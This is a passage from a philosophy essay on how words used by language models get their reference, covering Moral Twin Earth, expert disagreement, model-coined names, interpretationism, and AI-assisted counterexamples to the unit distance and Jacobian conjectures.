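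Väyrynen uses this condition to defend Boyd. If both communities go on reasoning about what is good, without bias, and their views converge, Boyd's theory implies that they were referring to the same property all along, which is the verdict Horgan and Timmons want. If their views never converge, the communities must differ in some other way. One may have started with many more false beliefs or have less reliable methods, or "good" may play a different role there. Väyrynen argues that it is not clear in any of these cases that the two communities refer to the same property, so the thought experiment no longer counts against Boyd.

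The defence works only if our judgement becomes unclear once we fill in the details, and it may not. Even if the two communities would never agree, they still seem to disagree about whether to kill the innocent person. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, think that another realist's attempt to escape their argument only helps show how deep the difficulty is.

Sayre-McCord has a different realist reply. He accepts that "good" refers to a kind but denies that science determines which kind. People ask chemists what water is, but they revise their views of what is good by improving their moral theories. Two communities might respond to different natural properties and still refer to the same *moral* kind, if the differences don't matter morally. This explains how the communities can disagree, but it leaves "good" without an accepted group of experts, because people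 with rival moral theories will also disagree about whose theory is best.

The most effective reply seems to be that Horgan and Timmons draw the wrong conclusion from the disagreement. Geirsson argues in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* that two people can have a genuine moral disagreement even if their words have different referents, because they can disagree about what to do. This allows "good" to borrow its reference much as "water" does, but it leaves a problem that Clarke-Doane (2026) raises in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Even if we know what we ought to do and what we "ought-twin" to do, in the other community's sense, we still have to decide which to follow. Clarke-Doane writes that "an omniscient semanticist could not resolve our practical dilemma", because knowing which property our own word refers to does not help us decide.

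Two models, each trained on one community's texts, could therefore both answer truthfully and recommend opposite actions. A single model trained on both communities' texts would inherit a referent and some false beliefs about it if Boyd is right, as with "atom", but a dispute if Horgan and Timmons are right. Boyd later raised another possibility, which Väyrynen mentions in a note. If two communities' views developed towards different and incomparable ways of living well, "good" might refer partially to each. The word's reference would then be indeterminate for a model trained on both communities' texts.

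### When experts disagree

Scientific experts disagree too, and it is not always obvious what they disagree about. Suppose seven out of ten specialists say arthritis can occur in the ligaments, and the other three say it can't. They may all mean the same disease by "arthritis" and disagree about whether it ever spreads beyond the joints. Or they may agree about everything that happens in joints and ligaments, and differ only over whether to call inflammation in a ligament "arthritis".

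Chalmers's rule that a description of the world must avoid the word in question suggests a way to tell whether specialists are disagreeing about the facts or about the word "arthritis". They would describe what happens in the ligaments without using that word or any equivalent. If they still disagree, the dispute is at least partly about the facts; otherwise it was about the word.

When two communities define a word differently, it may not be clear whether they have different concepts. Åsa Wikforss questioned Burge's arthritis argument by using his own view that experts' definitions can be false. If they can, perhaps the two communities in his story have one concept and two theories of the same disease. The community that applies "arthritis" more widely might even be our own in the future, after doctors have discovered that the disease can affect ligaments. Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled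 to stipulate, as he does, that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. This is a fair defence of a thought experiment, but nobody can make such a stipulation about real specialists. Sawyer also holds that finding out what a thing is and finding out what its name means are parts of the same project. Boyd similarly denies that a difference in definitions is enough to show that two groups are talking about different things.

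Some disputes may have no answer. Botanists have long disagreed about how many species of elm grow in Britain. Boyd argues that names of species must have blurred boundaries, because a new species develops through populations intermediate between it and the old one. Drawing a sharp line would misrepresent how evolution works. A model that learned from botanists on both sides might inherit a species name whose reference is partly indeterminate, although the botanists had made no mistake about any tree.

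In a dispute about facts, a model inherits one referent and conflicting beliefs about it, and the number of experts on each side is only a rough guide to who is right. Suppose each of the ten specialists has an 80% chance of being right, they make their mistakes independently, and both answers were equally likely to begin with. The odds that the seven are right are then

(0.8 / 0.2)^(7 − 3) = 256 to 1.

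But if all seven got their view from one textbook, which also had an 80% chance of being right, they count as a single opinion against three. The odds become (0.8 / 0.2)^(1 − 3), or 16 to 1 against them. A model that represented only what most specialists say would give the same answer in both cases. To do better, it would have to track where the specialists got their opinions.

Such a calculation makes no sense when the dispute is about the word. "Arthritis can occur in the ligaments" is true as the seven use the word and false as the three use it, and neither group is wrong about the disease. A model that sided with the seven because there were more of them would only be adopting the more common usage. Text can help a model recognise such a dispute, since specialists usually write more than their conclusions. If both groups describe the same changes in the ligaments and recommend the same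 treatment, the model has good evidence that they differ only about the word.

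## What happens when a model coins names or goes beyond what speakers know?

A model that learns the word "arthritis" from specialists who argue about it inherits the word's long history. But a model can also coin a name, which has no earlier reference to inherit. It can also reach a conclusion that none of the people it learned from had reached, which it could not do if it only repeated their verdicts.

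### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts using the name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text used it for him. This is a problem for the view they have been defending, that models have no intentions and all their text has derivative meaning.

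In their other example, which is even harder, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Robespierre's name appears in the training text, but nobody could have referred to the parts of this picture before the model drew it.

### Whose intention could fix a new name?

If a model has no intentions, perhaps a name it coins gets its reference from people's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the model's makers, the people who rate its answers in training, the user who writes the prompt, and the reader.

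Training on human ratings might tie a model's words to human purposes, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. But models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that they could do the naming tasks well enough to make an equally good case that their new names refer.

The argument that a model's makers give its words their meaning compares the model to a thermometer. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the number still stands for that temperature because the makers intended every reading to work that way. A model's makers might have an equally general intention about its words. But suppose one team builds a model to calculate how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same output had a meaning only when it came from the second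 team's copy.

A user might intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever the answer describes best. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program stringing words together at random could produce the same prompt. Nobody would then intend anything by it, but they judge that the name would still refer to Robespierre. This is their least convincing reply. On their own account, words combined at random don't form a meaningful sentence, so the model would not have received a request to choose a real person. Without that request, Marion Starlight could just as well be a fictional revolutionary with a life like Robespierre's.

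Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising option is to appeal to readers. Cappelen and Dever propose that what a model's text means depends on how readers would interpret it. A crude version of this proposal would give a meaning even to a sentence about Shakespeare that the wind had formed in the sand. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this result because they favour interpretations that give readers as much knowledge as possible, and the wind is too random to teach anyone about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald then imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog has not said anything in English. They accept that a better theory of this type might exclude the frog.

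They don't discuss whether the practice of naming could itself be inherited. The training text contains many passages in which people introduce a name by a description, as Le Verrier did with "Neptune". If a model's sentences can inherit their meaning, then "call the tower on the left Zeb" might inherit its usual function of making "Zeb" a name for that tower. This would explain the picture case, but it works less well for Marion Starlight, because most of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre, this is probably because the model drew its facts from text about him, which makes him what Evans would call their dominant source. Both explanations depart from Kripke's theory, in which introducing a name requires an intention.

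### Interpretationism

Lederman and Mahowald also offer a solution that keeps Kripke's requirement by holding that models do have intentions. It relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation lets people easily derive accurate predictions about many different situations. For example, knowing that someone wants coffee helps us predict when she will buy a cup and when she will have had enough. Supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its fall well, because gravity better predicts everything the desire would predict.

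If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would involve the training data and a vast number of learned parameters, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor, which doesn't require the model to be conscious. This helps even when the model makes something up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis would fail, and interpretationists would say that the model had no beliefs about Lu.

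If interpretationism is right, a model can intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, and the usual theory of naming applies. Lederman and Mahowald take the new names as some evidence that models have intentions, although they have some sympathy for denying that the new names refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the intentions meaning requires, and they would reject this solution because of how models process text. An interpretationist will answer that the details of processing don't matter if attributing attitudes to a model explains its behaviour well, so the objection works only against someone who already doubts interpretationism.

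A more troubling objection arises even if we accept the theory. The answers about Lu also fit the hypothesis that the model believes *people would say* that Lu holds office hours, and wants to write what people would write. This hypothesis makes almost the same predictions and is only slightly harder to use. If an interpretationist rejected it just for being less simple, whether the model has beliefs about Lu or about what people say would depend on a small difference in convenience. She should instead look at cases where the two hypotheses' predictions differ, because what people would say is false or because people have nothing to say. Two such cases occurred in mathematics in 2026.

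### Erdős's unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, one can get

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

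*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that "perhaps most experts" had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine contributors, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Bloom thinks people had spent most of their effort trying to prove it. To find the construction, a mathematician would have had to doubt Erdős, see promise in replacing his grid with more complicated number systems, and know a good deal about a distant branch of number theory. If a model had reproduced the specialists' view, its answer would have been that the conjecture was probably true.

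### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point to a new one by adding and multiplying its coordinates and fixed numbers. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. Many people, including the noted mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved that it can, but Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that all of these proofs contained subtle errors.

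On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, but F has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by substitution. For the second point, the last coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than a thousand terms in the determinant could have spoiled the result and all of them cancel, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

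In this case there was no consensus to contradict. Truong (2015), in *Some approaches toward the Jacobian conjecture*, noted that not all mathematicians believed the conjecture in higher dimensions, and that most participants at a 1997 conference had voted that it was false. *The Amazing Image Conjecture* (2010) describes the conjecture as difficult to generalise, "if true at all". A model that reproduced specialists' opinions could have reported these doubts, but the doubts would not have given it the map.

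A couple of days after the counterexample was announced, a blogger asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. This agreed with everything mathematicians had written until that week, but it was false. So a model may repeat an outdated verdict when asked what is known, even after a model from the same family has helped to refute it. The hypothesis that models write what people would write predicts Claude's answer, but not a model's help in finding the counterexample.

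### Old words, new results

The two results answer Erdős's and Keller's questions only if words such as "distance" and "polynomial" have their usual meanings in them. Mathematicians read the words that way, checked the results and found them correct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that only the readers gave the symbols any meaning, but they would still have to explain why such a long proof turned out to be correct when people read it in the usual way. The obvious explanation is that the model had learned to use the words as mathematicians do. This shows that a model can follow a community's usage very closely without adopting the community's opinions, though it doesn't prove that the model's words refer.

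Specialists could also build on the results in their own terms. Van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985 when he wrote *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He started from x + x²y, the simplest polynomial with certain properties that a counterexample needs, added the term x³z and made the simplest choice he could at each later step. He arrived at Alpöge's map again, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, records that an infinite family of counterexamples appeared a day after the announcement, and a geometric explanation three days after that. The unit distance proof also relied on established tools. The new part appears to be their use on this problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

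Models, like people, can therefore show semantic deference without epistemic deference. The OpenAI model's proof conflicts with Erdős's conjecture only because "distance" means the same in both, just as the gardener's disagreement with the botanists depends on a shared word.

These results also bear on new names. Proofs often introduce names, usually single letters, with phrases such as "let K be a number field with the following properties". Readers work out what K is from the definition, without needing to know what the writer had in mind. If a model's proof can introduce K in this way, the inherited practice of naming may be enough for some new names. Mathematicians named the new map themselves, and van den Essen calls it Alpöge's.

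### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Mathematicians have no causal contact with polynomials either, so a text-trained model is at no disadvantage here compared with people. The definition of a polynomial also settles what the word applies to. Unlike water, polynomials have no hidden structure that could make two communities with the same definition talk about different things.

OpenAI points out that mathematical problems are precise and that people can check potential proofs. Computers can do much of the checking. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed Alpöge's map with a proof-checking program called Isabelle. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a similar treatment of the unit distance proof in another such program, Lean. It reports 14,831 lines of code that assume only two earlier results,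 and the researchers compared their versions of those results with the published sources by hand. A program can check that each step follows from the last, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statements match what mathematicians meant by the originals.

Definitions alone could not show that the tree by the gardener's gate is an elm. A model might overturn a botanist's verdict by reasoning from leaf measurements and DNA, but somebody would first have to collect that data from the tree. The two mathematical results show that a model trained on human text can go beyond human verdicts when the text contains all the information it needs. To identify an elm, it would often need observations that nobody has written down.

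### Consulting a model as an expert

Putnam's ring buyer relies on people who can tell whether a metal is gold. A mathematician can now rely on a model in a similar way, and in July 2026 many people could still check what it produced. In Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that the Jacobian counterexample had already passed a check in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, says in the same article that people can confirm the result but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it.

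Relying on a model in this way is epistemic deference and gives the model no authority over what "polynomial" means. But the division of labour would change if people stopped learning to recognise things because they could ask a model. Gardeners, for example, would learn which trees are elms from a model that learned to use "elm" from botanists.

Suppose no human can identify elms any more, but gardeners still describe leaves and bark to a model that can classify trees from descriptions. A gardener can't tell on her own that her tree is an elm, and neither can the model, since it has no access to the tree, but together they can. This fits Putnam's account, which requires only that the community as a whole has the ability, provided the model counts as part of the community or as one of its instruments.

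### When nobody looks at the trees

The arrangement fails if the gardeners stop describing trees and instead repeat what models have written about elms, while later models learn from what the gardeners write. Everyone would then be deferring to someone who was also deferring. If "elm" had started out this way, it would never have referred to anything, as Kripke's circularity objection and Recanati's Groundedness Thesis both imply.

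But "elm" did not start out this way. On Evans's account, a name such as "Cicero" can still refer to its bearer after its producers, the people who had dealings with him, have died. If words for kinds work similarly, "elm" would still refer to elms after the last botanist had retired and only the circle of gardeners and models remained, because botanists and others once used it for those trees.

People would, however, lose the ability to find mistakes. Take the botanists who judged 1,000 trees and got 950 right. Suppose that nobody looks at the trees again, and that in each round of copying between people and models, a random 2% of the answers change from yes to no or from no to yes. If the share of correct answers is a, then after the next round it is

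0.98a + 0.02(1 − a) = 0.96a + 0.02.

After ten rounds, the share has fallen from 95% to about 80%. But each round's answers match the previous round's on 98% of the trees, so people who compared their own answers with a model's would see almost no disagreement. Someone who could still recognise an elm would notice the problem after visiting a few dozen trees.

Elms still exist, so anyone who used the old descriptions to find and examine the trees could become a new producer. That is no longer possible with Cicero. Polynomials don't require it, because anyone with the definition can check a claim about them.

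### Could models change what a word refers to?

A word's reference might also shift while people are still dealing with the things around them. Suppose models began to call zelkovas, trees that look rather like elms, "elms", and nurseries and gardeners followed them. At first the labels would be wrong. But if people went on planting, selling and discussing zelkovas as "elms" for long enough, and nobody maintained the older usage, those trees could become the dominant source of what people associated with the word. "Elm" would then have changed its reference through people's dealings with the trees, without anyone intending it, roughly as "Madagascar" did. Koch and Wiegmann's experiments with "water" and "salt" suggest that ordinary speakers would accept such a change.

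Models already contribute to the text from which people and later models learn. Gao discloses that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and writing of the paper on the Jacobian counterexamples. Some words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", have become more common in scientific abstracts since chatbots came into wide use. Part of that rise probably comes from abstracts that chatbots helped to write, and a word can become more common without changing what it means or refers to. Better evidence of a change in reference would be chatbot users starting to apply a word to different things, and continuing after someone familiar with those things had corrected them.
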